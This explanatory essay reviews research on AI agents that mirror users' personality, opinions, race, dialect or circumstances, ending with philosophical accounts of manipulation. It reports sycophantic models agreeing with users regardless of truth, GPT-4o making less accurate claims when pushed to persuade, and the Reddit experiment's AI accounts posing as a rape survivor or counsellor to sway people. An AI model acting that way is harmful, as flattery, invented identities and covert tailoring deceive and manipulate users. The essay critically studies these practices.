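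Only one speaker represented each combination of gender and personality, so listeners may have liked the extroverted woman for her accent or way of reading rather than her extroversion. The same problem limits what the studies can show about matching personalities. Earlier studies that the researchers review also had mixed results. Drivers liked and trusted an in-car assistant more when its personality matched theirs, but matching a virtual human's level of extroversion to its user's had no benefit in a mental-health programme.

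### A thousand conversations with GPT-5

The GPT-5 experiment by Eder and colleagues was much larger and tested personality and opinions together. Its 1,000 participants were a representative sample of people in the UK. They first completed a personality questionnaire and answered four questions on one of five topics, such as whether the rich should pay more tax. They then discussed the topic with the model for three to five minutes, rated the model, and answered the four questions again.

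People trusted a model more when it shared their opinion, with a standardised effect of about 0.22, which is roughly comparable to a correlation of that size. The effect of sharing their personality was −0.07, so if anything it slightly reduced trust. Opinion also mattered more than personality for perceived competence (0.19 against −0.06) and satisfaction (0.16 against −0.05).

Opinions ran from −2 (strongly against the motion) to 2 (strongly for it). Based on the published regression coefficients, someone one point away from neutral would, on average, rate their trust in a model at 3.66 out of 5 if it took their side and 3.13 if it took the other, which is a large difference for a one-line instruction to make.

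However, a model that shared the user's opinion also made the conversation more pleasant, so people may have been rating the approval rather than the shared opinion. In a sample transcript, an extroverted model on the user's side starts several replies with words such as "Exactly!" and "Absolutely!". The opposing model questioned its user's beliefs throughout the conversation. Testing a model that agrees with the user's conclusion but criticises their reasons would help to separate the effect of approval from that of shared opinion.

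Introverted and extroverted participants rated the extroverted model similarly, but their ratings of the introverted model differed. By the same kind of calculation, an introvert one point below the midpoint would rate trust in the introverted model at 3.17 and in the extroverted model at 3.47. An extrovert one point above the midpoint would give the introverted model 3.56 and the extroverted model 3.39. As with AIBO, both would slightly favour the model with the opposite personality.

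Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a model that was also reserved. Participants did exchange slightly fewer messages with the introverted model. Another possibility is that people have grown used to outgoing chatbots and expect them.

The introverted model may also have been too extreme to feel like a match. On a personality questionnaire, it scored 1.27 for extroversion on a scale from 1 to 5, while the extroverted model scored 5.00. Most participants were near the middle. A mildly reserved person might like a mildly reserved assistant but be put off by one that barely talks.

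### Why did the disagreeing model change more minds?

People rated the model as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their opinions more after talking to a model that didn't. Two equations, using the published coefficients, describe what happened to the average participant. On the same scale from −2 to 2,

after talking to the model arguing for: new opinion = 0.19 + 0.81 × old opinion

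after talking to the model arguing against: new opinion = −0.21 + 0.90 × old opinion

Someone who started at −1 and talked to the model arguing for the motion would move 0.38 points towards the model, to −0.62. Someone who started at 1 would stay there. On average across both sides, a person one point from neutral moved about 0.35 points towards a model that disagreed with them and 0.05 towards one that agreed.

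The way "persuasive" was measured explains part of the puzzle. Participants rated whether the chatbot was persuasive, was convincing and argued compellingly. These are judgements about the quality of an argument, and people usually think an argument is good when they already believe its conclusion. Nobody asked participants whether the model had changed their minds, and people are not very good at telling whether an AI has influenced them.

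A person who already agrees with the model also has less room to move towards it. Eder and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because only 3% of participants had reached the end of the scale, but it can also matter for people well short of the end. If everyone moves a tenth of the way towards a model whose position is 2, a user at −1 is three points away and moves 0.3, while a user at 1 is one point away and moves 0.1. The user who disagrees moves three times as far, even though both respond to the model in the same way.

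Regression to the mean is a more serious problem and could produce the whole difference. People's answers to the same questions vary a little from one occasion to the next. Someone who scores 1 the first time is somewhat more likely to have scored above her usual level than below it, so people with that score will, on average, score slightly closer to the middle the second time, even if nothing has happened in between.

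The average slope in the two equations is about 0.85. Suppose that people who had talked to no one would also have shown a slope of 0.85. A person at 1 would then have drifted to 0.85 anyway. This drift of 0.15 looks like movement towards a model that disagrees with her, and like movement away from one that agrees. Correcting for it gives

disagreeing model: 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20

agreeing model: 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20

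On this assumption, the two models were equally persuasive. The agreeing model strengthened people's opinions as much as the disagreeing one weakened them, but the drift hid the strengthening. The assumption may be too strong, since people who answer the same four questions twice within about ten minutes will remember some of their answers. But Eder and colleagues had no group that answered twice without discussing the topic, so we can't tell from their data how large the drift was.

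*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) did include such a control group. Language models tried to persuade UK adults about political issues, and the researchers compared the participants' opinions afterwards with those of people who had had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with the model. Regression to the mean can't explain this result, because control participants who disagreed would have drifted towards the middle too.

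People who disagree with a model therefore probably do move further, though Eder and colleagues' figures may exaggerate the gap, since much of it may reflect that these people started further from the model's position. An operator can't use high ratings for persuasiveness as evidence that an agent changes minds. Nor do these findings make disagreement a good sales technique.

The experiment by Eder and colleagues also can't show whether trust gained from agreement on one subject carries over to another, because it measured opinions only on the topic under discussion. That question matters most for the insurance call, where the agent might agree with the caller about taxes, gain her trust, and then recommend an insurance policy. Researchers could test this by having a model agree or disagree with people about space exploration and then give everyone the same financial advice.

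Studies of conversational style suggest that trusting a chatbot more may not change what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality while it asked people to give to charity. These changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic it seemed, but did not consistently affect donations.

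### Agreement that nobody designed

A chatbot can come to share its user's opinions without anyone intending it. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers commonly train models on human feedback by asking people which of several answers they prefer and adjusting the model to produce more answers like those. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Earlier research cited by Eder and colleagues found that this training rewards agreement with a user's stated opinion whether or not the opinion is correct.

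Their own results show how strong that incentive could be. People thought a model that shared their opinions was more competent as well as more pleasant, so a developer who asked raters to judge only competence might still reward agreement. Memory of past conversations can add to the effect, because the model can then match the user's opinions before she states them.

Sycophancy is a form of resemblance because the model's apparent opinions depend on the user's. A socialist and a conservative who ask the same model about taxes may each get an answer close to their own view. Unlike a persona with fixed opinions, a sycophantic model can match every user, and its answers can change when a user's opinions do.

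A sycophantic model's agreement is weak evidence that the user is right. Suppose an independent adviser agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right and 30% when she is wrong. The adviser's agreement should multiply the odds that she is right by 80/30, or about 2.7. If a sycophantic model agrees 95% of the time when she is right and 90% when she is wrong, its agreement should multiply those odds by only 95/90, or about 1.06. A user who treats the model as an independent adviser will become far too confident that she is right.

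It is unclear how much this affects people's beliefs over time. In the GPT-5 experiment, five minutes of agreement made people noticeably more extreme if the agreeing model really moved them by 0.20 points, but hardly affected them if regression to the mean was negligible. Either way, a single conversation can't show what months of agreement would do. Eder and colleagues also consider it an open question how far today's assistants already match their users' opinions.

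### How much does matching matter beside the argument?

An AI can also use what it knows about a person to tailor its arguments without becoming more like them. For example, it might tell a retired nurse that a new tax would pay for hospitals. It would resemble her if it spoke in her reserved manner or claimed to share her politics. Much of the research on "personalised" persuasion concerns tailored arguments, so its results don't directly show whether resemblance makes an AI more persuasive.

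In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), people debated online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal data about the participant, which Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* lists as gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation. GPT-4 could use these data to choose arguments, but the experiment did not assign it the participant's personality or opinions.

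The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900 participants. When GPT-4 had the personal data, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the pairs in which one did better than the other. The odds in its favour were therefore

64.4 / 35.6 ≈ 1.81

or about 81% better than even, with a 95% interval from 26% to 161%. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 was 64.4% more persuasive, as Gizmodo reported.

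Without personal data, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not significant (p = 0.31 in the 2024 version). Directly comparing GPT-4 with and without the data is a better test of their effect than comparing each condition with humans, because one of those results can be significant and the other not even when the gap between them is due to chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a far larger scale. Across three experiments, 76,977 people each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In the later experiments, the researchers also used nine facts about the participant, such as age, education and party, to train models or to select the replies most likely to persuade that person.

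Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single personalisation method added more than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. On that estimate, personalisation increased persuasion about as much as one or two extra claims.

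The researchers also tested a strategy closer to resemblance. Models presented their position in terms of the participant's own moral values, so they appeared to start from the same beliefs. This did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. But the models still argued for an assigned position, and none adopted the participant's personality. The experiments therefore can't rule out a benefit from resemblance, though they give an operator little reason to expect a large one.

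These results don't necessarily conflict with the debates. A benefit of half a point would be almost impossible to detect with 900 people, and the range of possible effects in the debates is very wide. Results from other studies are also mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which messages that GPT-4 tailored to as many as nine personal attributes did no better on average than a good generic message. It also describes political advertisements that people found slightly more persuasive when the ads suited their personality.

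According to the survey, a model with personal data has every option available to a model without it, and more. Used well, the data should never make the model less persuasive, so the useful question is which methods help and by how much. The same reasoning applies to resemblance. A company could test thousands of combinations of manner and opinion on its users and keep whichever sold the most, and it might find an effective one that researchers have missed.

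For now, factual claims are the more effective means of persuasion, but they needn't be true. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of accurate claims it made fell from 78% to 62%. A chatbot that shares none of its user's opinions or mannerisms can still mislead her with many plausible claims.

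## What happens when an agent adopts the user's race, dialect or life story?

An agent with a Black woman's name and photograph seems to belong to a group, and one that talks about losing its job seems to have a past. Software has no group or past, so its match with a user's social identity is partly fictional, unlike a match made by blending faces or copying a voice.

The agent's invented identity is also much of its appeal. A user may hope that someone from her own background will need less explained and be less likely to look down on her. Other people have no grounds to object when an avatar copies the user's own facial features, but members of a group may object to how an agent portrays them, even when its user is happy.

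### A counsellor of the client's own race

Psychotherapists have long debated whether to match clients with therapists of their own race. *Design and Evaluation of a Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (Liao, 2021) describes a meta-analysis by Cabral and Smith in which clients preferred therapists of their own race and saw them somewhat more positively. African Americans had the strongest preference, and their therapy also went slightly better when they were matched. But only 14% of American therapists were non-white, while 38% of Americans belonged to racial or ethnic minorities. A chatbot can have any face, so it could in principle offer everyone a counsellor of their own race.

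In *Racial mirroring effects on human-agent interaction in psychotherapeutic conversations*, Liao, He and He (2020) randomly assigned 212 people to a chatbot with a persona of their own race, a persona of another race, or no human persona. They reported that matching, which they call racial mirroring, influenced how close people felt to the agent, how satisfied they were, how comfortable they felt disclosing things, whether they wanted to continue, and how close they expected the relationship to become.

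Liao's dissertation extends the experiment to 406 people. The chatbot had eight human personas, including Molly, Darnell and Camila, and a genderless robot persona called Robbie. All nine followed the same script, which asked about the person's biggest challenge, their feelings about it, their goal and a first step towards it. Only a photograph and a name indicated race, so the experiment tested the effect of those cues alone. One of the chatbot's lines was "I know I'm not real", and it never claimed to have experienced racism or to have grown up anywhere.

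Across all 406 people, matching made no significant difference to any outcome. Liao then analysed each racial group separately and found differences among the 165 White participants. The last column below shows the gap between same-race and different-race personas divided by its standard error, which is estimated from Liao's published standard errors.

| Outcome (scale) | Same race | Different race | Robot | Gap ÷ standard error |
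|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness (1–6) | 3.47 | 3.22 | 3.33 | 2.0 |
| Expected future closeness (1–7) | 3.71 | 3.21 | 3.56 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.48 | 3.30 | 3.52 | 2.8 |
| Wish to continue (1–100) | 64.93 | 61.47 | 62.93 | 1.8 |
| Would recommend it (1–100) | 61.68 | 60.09 | 61.68 | 0.9 |
| Comfort disclosing (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.93 | 3.90 | −2.3 |

Of the six gaps Liao describes as significant, only those in satisfaction and expected future closeness remain significant after correcting for the three group comparisons made on each outcome. The correction requires a gap of about 2.4 standard errors. There may also be an error in the analysis, because the published tests list 216 degrees of freedom, which must be smaller than the number of people analysed, and only 165 were.

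If the averages are right, designers can learn most from the comparison with Robbie, the robot. The same-race persona didn't significantly outperform Robbie on any of the six outcomes, so White participants may have responded less warmly to a counsellor of another race, rather than more warmly to one of their own. If so, an operator could avoid the problem by giving the chatbot no race.

White participants, however, were less comfortable disclosing information to a same-race persona. Liao suggests that people worry more about being judged by someone from their own group. If so, matching could make a counselling chatbot less effective, since it depends on what clients are willing to say. But accounts of this result conflict. In the discussion chapter, Liao says that a shared identity made people more comfortable, and *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024), a paper on synthetic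 speech, describes the 2020 experiment the same way.

The groups of Black, Asian and Latino participants, with 71 to 93 people each, were too small to support a conclusion, but their stated preferences were clearer. When Liao showed participants all nine personas and asked which they would like to talk to, 78% of Black participants and 67% of Asian participants chose one of their own race, compared with 60% overall. This question resembles the face experiments, in which participants chose between nearly identical pictures, because the personas all used the same script and participants had little except race, sex and looks to choose by.

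In later interviews, only four of 16 people specifically asked for an agent of their own race. One of them, a Black woman, said she would feel more comfortable with Ebony, a Black persona, because she could relate to her. Another interviewee said an agent with his own background might not offer the outside perspective he wanted.

### Accents and dialects

An agent can also signal a shared background through its accent, or through a dialect, which has its own grammar and vocabulary as well as pronunciation. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* cites a study by Tamagawa and colleagues in which people thought better of healthcare robots that had an accent like their own, and research in which children did better at reading and comprehension tasks with voices from their own culture. However, other researchers have found that people formed negative impressions of agents with their own group's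 accent, at least when the accent came from another language.

Most of the recent evidence concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. "She be working late", for example, means that she regularly works late, not that she is doing so now. An estimated 80% of African Americans speak it (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025, *Finding A Voice*).

For *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which kind of English they wanted software to use in seven situations, such as customer-service chats and email completion. Participants could choose mainstream English, African American English, a switch between the two, automatic detection of how the user talks, or no preference. Most answers favoured either mainstream English or the switch. People leaned towards mainstream English in formal settings, especially email,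 and were more open to African American English in casual ones.

Automatic detection is the option closest to covert tailoring, because the system matches the user without being asked. People generally preferred the switch, but they accepted automatic detection more readily for text messages. There, the software completes the user's own sentences, so matching her dialect mainly saves her from making corrections.

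Finch and colleagues tested how people react to African American English itself. They took 100 written conversations between a user and someone in a role such as doctor, teacher or shop assistant. Three language models translated that person's lines into the dialect at three strengths. Twelve university students who regularly spoke the dialect then rated the results, along with a version in standard English.

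The standard version scored highest on every quality, and its lead was especially large for trustworthiness and suitability for the role. Ratings fell as the dialect got stronger. At the highest strength, the models respelled words to imitate pronunciation more than three times per turn on average, which may have made the text read like a caricature. The researchers had also asked the models to talk like a middle-aged woman, but the students said most of them sounded like a young man.

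The result was different when eight students heard the conversations spoken in either an African American voice or a standard American one. They preferred the African American voice, especially when its wording was standard English. When both voices used that wording, the African American voice scored higher on every measure of how well the agent communicated, including warmth, trustworthiness and similarity to the students. Wording with a little dialect still scored fairly well, but wording with a lot of dialect scored badly.

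An accent may therefore be a safer match than a dialect, although eight people are too few to establish that. Each accent also came from a single speaker, so the students may have preferred one woman's voice rather than her accent. They were judging recordings of a conversation in which the user had a standard American voice. The agent matched the listening student but not the user, so the experiment measured reactions to overhearing such an agent rather than using one.

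### Liking a dialect and relying on its speaker

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) measured what people did as well as what they said. They recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 people who used queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about small details, such as the colour of someone's watch. For each question, one of two AI agents suggested an answer, which participants could use or ignore. One agent used standard English and the other used the participant's own dialect or slang.

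Speakers of African American English accepted suggestions slightly more often from the standard agent than from the one that used their dialect (d = 0.12). They also trusted the standard agent more (d = 0.19), found it more satisfying and less frustrating, and clearly preferred it overall. Using the dialect did not make the agent feel more like a real presence.

Queer slang made the agent feel more present (d = 0.23), a feeling close to rapport, but people also found it more frustrating. Trust and overall preference hardly differed between the two agents, and the slang didn't make people more likely to take the agent's advice. According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on the standard agent, but for queer slang the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

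The two groups also described the agents differently. Positive emotions came up in 32% of the comments about queer slang (one person wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!") but in only about 4% of the comments on African American English.

The agents' wording may explain part of the dislike. To produce queer slang, the researchers had GPT-4 imitate drag performers such as RuPaul, whose stage speech is deliberately exaggerated. One participant objected that even people who use the slang "don't talk like that constantly". For both groups, the researchers kept only phrases that at least four of five checkers could identify as the intended dialect or slang. This made the difference noticeable, but it also removed the subtler phrases that a real speaker might use with a stranger.

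The main analysis excluded anyone who hadn't recognised the dialect, which left about 400 people in each group. The results therefore apply to a match that users notice. The task may also have affected the results. People who want a fact about a wristwatch have little use for intimacy, and they might respond differently to the same dialect when talking about a bad day.

### Appropriation, representation and choice

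Several participants objected on principle. One disliked "the idea of AI using such language", especially if the programmer wasn't Black. Others thought the agents were mocking them.

The charge of appropriation depends on the dialect's history. Speakers of African American English have faced discrimination at school and at work because of how they talk, and many avoid using it outside private life. A company that gives an agent the dialect hopes to gain the warmth between people who share that history without having faced the discrimination itself. Basoah and colleagues point out that people can also give offence by adopting the speech of a minority they are talking to. An agent that switches dialect after guessing the user's race risks the same offence, and may also guess wrong.

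People can object to an agent's imitation of a dialect as appropriation however good the imitation is. Sandoval and colleagues had 228 Black Americans judge text that continued real interviews and social media posts. With suitable instructions and examples, language models produced African American English that the judges found as authentic as the human original and didn't consider mocking or offensive. That answers the complaint about caricature, but some people could see a perfect imitation as more serious appropriation.

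Representation is also a reason for agents to use other dialects, because an assistant that always speaks mainstream English treats one group's speech as neutral and everyone else's as a departure from it. The low ratings for dialect may partly reflect the same stigma. One participant said that the agent using African American English sounded as though it didn't know "how to speak proper English". If people prefer standard English because they have learned to associate it with competence, that preference could weaken as they hear more agents speak other dialects.

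Letting users choose avoids part of this dispute. A user who turns on African American English has decided that it is welcome, and the operator doesn't have to infer her race. But her choice doesn't settle whether the agent portrays the group fairly, which also matters to people who never use it.

An operator who wants to serve these users might do better to start by making sure the agent understands their dialect. If it does, it doesn't need to adopt the dialect itself. Sandoval and colleagues cite 2020 tests of commercial speech recognition that found error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers.

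Giving a model a race can also change its character in ways that nobody requested. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to AI companions whose instructions varied in race but didn't mention any stereotypes. In all three models tested, companions described as Asian men scored as more submissive than those described as White men. In the two open-weight models, companions described as Black, Hispanic and Indigenous men scored as more aggressive. The models were small, and questionnaire answers may not predict how a companion behaves in conversation. But if the pattern carries over, an Asian man who gets a companion of his own race would also get a more deferential one.

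Wang and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who used AI companions. Some wanted a companion of their own background because it would feel familiar, while others wanted one of another background for a different perspective. They disagreed about which portrayals were meaningful and which were stereotypes. Some rejected obvious racial signals but still expected the companion's answers to be culturally distinctive, which would be hard to design for.

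### A character with the same worry

A system can also match a user's situation instead of her group. The in-group personas that Oh and colleagues built with GPT-4o work like this:

1. A first chatbot asks the user about a worry and her circumstances. It gives no advice.
2. After every two turns, the model checks whether it has at least three distinct and relevant facts about her, such as her education, her goals and how she feels. If not, the chatbot asks more questions.
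3. The model lists what it knows about her and what it doesn't. It may use only the first list to invent characters, so that it doesn't guess at the rest.
4. It writes five characters. Each has a background similar to the user's and a story of how they overcame the same worry, but details such as age or profession differ.
5. The user reads the profiles and picks one. The system adds that profile to the chatbot's instructions, and she talks to the character.

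The researchers' example starts with a 27-year-old computer science graduate who is interested in AI research and feels behind his peers. One of the resulting characters is a 26-year-old computer science graduate who couldn't get a research job at first. He reproduced published papers, blogged about them, contacted researchers and eventually joined a start-up. The instructions are to create a character who shares the user's main circumstances but is not a copy.

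Oh and colleagues randomly assigned 210 Americans with real career concerns to three equal groups. The first group talked to a matched character. The second talked to a chatbot that sometimes mentioned a preference or feeling of its own, unrelated to the user's situation, and the third to a chatbot with no persona. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or strayed off topic, which left 57, 59 and 54 people in the respective groups.

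Average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, included these:

| Statement | Matched character | Generic disclosure | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is very relevant to me | 5.75 | 4.24 | 4.19 |
| I feel a bond with it | 4.26 | 3.25 | 2.89 |
| It has a personal interest in me | 4.25 | 3.41 | 3.02 |
| I enjoyed interacting with it | 5.54 | 4.76 | 4.70 |
| I felt comfortable with it | 5.61 | 5.58 | 5.41 |

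Five of the six rapport ratings, all but comfort, rose significantly across the three groups. For the sense of a bond, the published correlations convert to d ≈ 0.72 versus no persona and d ≈ 0.52 versus generic disclosure. Both effects are much larger than those of self-morphs or copied nods. Of seven ratings of the conversation itself, only engagement rose significantly after correction for multiple tests.

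The researchers used one-sided tests, which checked only for an increase in the order they had predicted. This halves the p-values, but the same results remain significant when the p-values are doubled. The more serious problem is that one-sided tests can't show that a persona made anything worse.

The user's choice is a bigger problem because only people in the matched group read five profiles and picked the one they liked best. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the ratings. Picking a character could make it feel more relevant even if it didn't resemble the user.

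The study could have separated the effect of choosing a character from the effect of resemblance by having one group choose among five characters invented for somebody else. But no participant talked to a mismatched character. The researchers paired characters with the wrong users only to check that an automated rating could detect the mismatch. The rating for shared background was 3.42 out of 4 for the right user and 0.17 for the wrong one.

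The characters also gave more information. A story about how someone got a promotion contains practical suggestions, which people might rate as relevant whoever the story is about. Researchers could test this by having a chatbot tell the same story about a third person instead of about itself.

Sympathetic wording can't explain the higher ratings, because the matched characters used less of it than either of the other chatbots. Users disclosed something personal after 62% of a character's personal disclosures, compared with 25% of its other remarks. But the matched characters didn't lead people to reveal more overall. Users' average depth of disclosure, which GPT-4o rated from 0 to 3, was 0.78 with a matched character, 1.11 with generic disclosure and 0.90 with no persona. People may have spent more of the conversation asking about the character's career and less talking about their own.

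The experiment measured rapport after a single short conversation. It didn't measure whether people trusted the character or acted on its advice, so stronger rapport might have had no effect on either.

### Memories of things that never happened

A human mentor's story about changing careers is weak evidence that her method works, since it worked at least once. An invented character's story doesn't provide even that evidence, and here the instructions required all five characters to overcome their worry. Someone who reads all five stories may conclude that people in her position usually succeed, although the model has no record of anyone who tried and failed.

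Users may know that a chatbot has no past and still respond to its stories with their own. *Dialoging Resonance* (2021) describes a chatbot that said it had been stuck at its house for a week during the pandemic. The user replied, "I didn't know chatbots had a house!" and then described their own time at home.

*CompanionSim* (2026), a study of companionship behaviour in chatbots, found that "personal relationship claims", which seem to mean claims about relationships in the chatbot's own supposed life, lowered both emotional trust in the chatbot and confidence in its competence. But reminders that the chatbot was an AI also reduced confidence in its competence and made it less likable. Removing a false life story for the sake of honesty therefore won't necessarily make users trust or like a chatbot more.

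Oh and colleagues limited their experiment to career problems and warn against using such characters for trauma or medical advice. They say that in those settings, a machine that pretends to have shared a user's suffering could create undue trust and discourage the user from seeking professional help. The warning is reasonable, but the boundary may be hard to maintain. A conversation about losing a job can quickly turn into one about depression, and by then the character has already claimed to have been through the same thing.

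### Advertisements, Liv and Reddit

Outside the laboratory, software can match people by race even when nobody has requested it. In a 2022 study, Levi Kaplan and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements picturing different people, using both stock photographs and computer-generated faces. Facebook showed the pictures of Black people to an audience with a larger share of Black users, and the pictures of older people to an older audience. The match resulted from the delivery system's predictions of who would respond to each advertisement.

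In 2023, under a settlement with the US Department of Justice, Facebook's owner, Meta, began adjusting the audiences for housing advertisements so that the mix of sexes and estimated races more closely matched that of everyone eligible to see them. It then extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit. The settlement didn't cover advertisements for most other products, and court supervision of it was due to end in June 2026.

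Although agents differ from advertisements, a company that used sales to decide which face and name its agent showed each user could also end up matching people by race without any employee intending it.

In 2023 Meta introduced a set of AI profiles on Instagram and Facebook, including Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of two". As Wang and colleagues recount, Liv talked about celebrating Juneteenth and Kwanzaa and about her mother's fried chicken and collard greens, which critics later called a caricature. Meta shut the profiles down after they attracted wide attention in 2025.

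Press reports in January 2025 also said that Liv had described its own ethnic background differently to different users. If the model inferred each user's background and adjusted its own to match, this was user-matched design, whether or not Meta intended it. But language models often invent details that their instructions leave out, and can invent different ones each time. To tell which happened, researchers would need many users from each background to ask Liv the same questions, and could then check whether its answers followed the user's background or varied at random. Liv's own explanation would not help much, because a chatbot can invent that too.

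Liv had a public profile, so users could compare what it had told each of them. A private assistant that gave each user a different life story would be much harder to catch.

In the best-known field experiment, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, the accounts posted more than a thousand comments to people who didn't know they were talking to software. Some accounts claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a model estimated the reader's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts and used these to tailor the argument.

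The researchers told the forum's moderators only after they had finished. In a draft, they reported that the accounts changed people's minds several times as often as human commenters did. After an outcry, they decided not to publish the results.

The draft can't show whether the false identities helped, because the researchers compared ways of tailoring an argument, not accounts with and without a claimed identity. The invented people also seem to have matched the topic more than the reader. A Black man who criticises Black Lives Matter may persuade a White reader because he seems to have inside knowledge and no obvious bias, rather than because they have anything in common. People who chose a career mentor in Oh and colleagues' experiment at least knew they were talking to a chatbot, whereas the forum's users had no reason to doubt that a supposed survivor was describing her own life.

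## When does resemblance become illegitimate influence?

The Reddit accounts used false identities, which makes them easy to condemn. Most user-matched designs, such as a voice agent that comes to sound like its caller, can work without saying anything false. Many callers would still feel wronged if they found out. Several philosophical theories of manipulation could explain why, but which designs count as manipulative depends on the theory.

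### Four cases

Four invented cases illustrate the disagreement. A woman who wants to run more builds a coaching app and gives the coach her own face. A mental-health clinic offers an AI counsellor and lets patients choose the race of its avatar. A bank uses a voice agent to sell loans, and the agent's voice gradually becomes more like each caller's during the call, without disclosure. A company trains a companion chatbot solely to keep people talking, and over time it picks up each user's slang, opinions and sense of humour. Nobody at the company planned this or has noticed it.

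The companion is a plausible example. Eder and colleagues found that people rate a chatbot more highly when it shares their opinions, so a system that learns from what users enjoy could gradually come to resemble them.

These systems don't force anyone to do anything, but they don't rely only on good reasons either. Philosophers usually place manipulation between coercion and rational persuasion, but plenty of harmless influence falls there too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of dressing up for a date or a job interview. One good suit is hardly evidence of what a person is like day to day, yet few people would call wearing it manipulation. A useful theory of manipulation has to distinguish cases like this from cases like the bank's voice.

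### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness in how someone makes decisions, which is easier the more they know about that person. Manipulation doesn't leave the target able to see what is happening and decide how to respond, as an argument or even a threat would. On this view the main harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to act for reasons she recognises as her own, and it can occur without any financial loss.

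The bank fits this description closely. A caller assumes that the agent sounds the same to everyone, but the bank varies how it sounds from caller to caller in order to win their trust. Since she hears only her own call, she has little chance of finding out.

An influence can be open in the relevant sense even if the user doesn't understand the psychology behind it, as long as they roughly understand its purpose. Otherwise the runner's coach would be manipulative too, since the runner probably can't say why her own face gets her out of bed. A smoker who sees a diseased lung on a cigarette packet knows that the health authorities want to put him off smoking, even if he knows nothing about how disgust works. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the same pictures to get smokers to drink instead, smokers would be wrong about their purpose and could fairly complain of manipulation. Similarly,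 the clinic isn't manipulating patients as long as they are right about why it offers them a choice of avatar, but it would be if it used the resulting rapport to sell them a more expensive treatment plan.

Defenders of this view also require that somebody intends to hide the influence, so the companion chatbot doesn't count as manipulative. But if an engineer finds the pattern in the logs and the company keeps quiet because the pattern is good for business, the chatbot becomes manipulative by their standard, although nothing has changed for its users. That may be the right way to decide whether to blame the company, but it seems an odd way to decide whether something is wrong with the chatbot.

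In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden, pointing out that a guilt trip can be obvious and still manipulative. One of his examples is a marketing expert who starts to see advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty. She had no plans for children, and she knows why the advertisements appear and who profits, but they still make her doubt her decision. Similarly, a phonetician who rang the bank might notice the voice drifting and still warm to it.

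Klenk also argues that the requirement puts the burden on the wrong person. If an influence stops being manipulation once the target spots it, callers can seem at fault for not listening carefully enough, and a government may prefer to educate them rather than restrain the bank.

Knowing that a voice is meant to appeal to you gives you a reason to discount the appeal, but may not make the voice less appealing. The usual argument about known influences therefore seems too hasty for voices and faces. It holds that a person who knows about an influence can weigh it like any other fact, so if she gives in, she has either acted on a bad reason or been coerced by pressure she couldn't resist.

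### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) treats the direction of an influence as more important than whether anyone can see it. He describes beliefs, desires and emotions as levers, each with an ideal setting. Ideally, a person believes what is true, attends to what is relevant, and wants what she thinks she has most reason to want. Her emotions suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it. Someone manipulates her by trying to move a lever away from what the manipulator takes to be its ideal setting.

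The same technique can therefore be manipulation or help. On Noggle's account, a psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient desires that the patient thinks she has reason to have is practising therapy. The runner's coach is also helping, because the runner already believes she should run and wants the motivation to do it.

The bank can manipulate callers without giving them a false belief. Noggle counts it as manipulation to get someone to give an irrelevant fact more weight than it deserves, as a red herring does even when it is true. If the bank's designers know that a voice has no bearing on whether a loan is good, but want it to influence callers anyway, they are manipulating them. They aren't manipulating anyone if they sincerely believe that callers are too suspicious of an excellent loan and that a familiar voice brings their trust up to where it should be.

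Noggle accepts results like this. He says that even a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating his listeners, though we should condemn him on other grounds. This is a problem in the bank's case, because sales departments tend to believe in their products and outsiders can't check whether they do. Noggle concludes that manipulation is a poor target for blame or punishment and that people should examine their own intentions instead. Some philosophers avoid the problem by asking whether the target's belief or emotion is faulty, whatever the influencer thinks. We would then have to find out whether the loan was good and whether the callers' trust was justified, but evidence can at least settle those questions.

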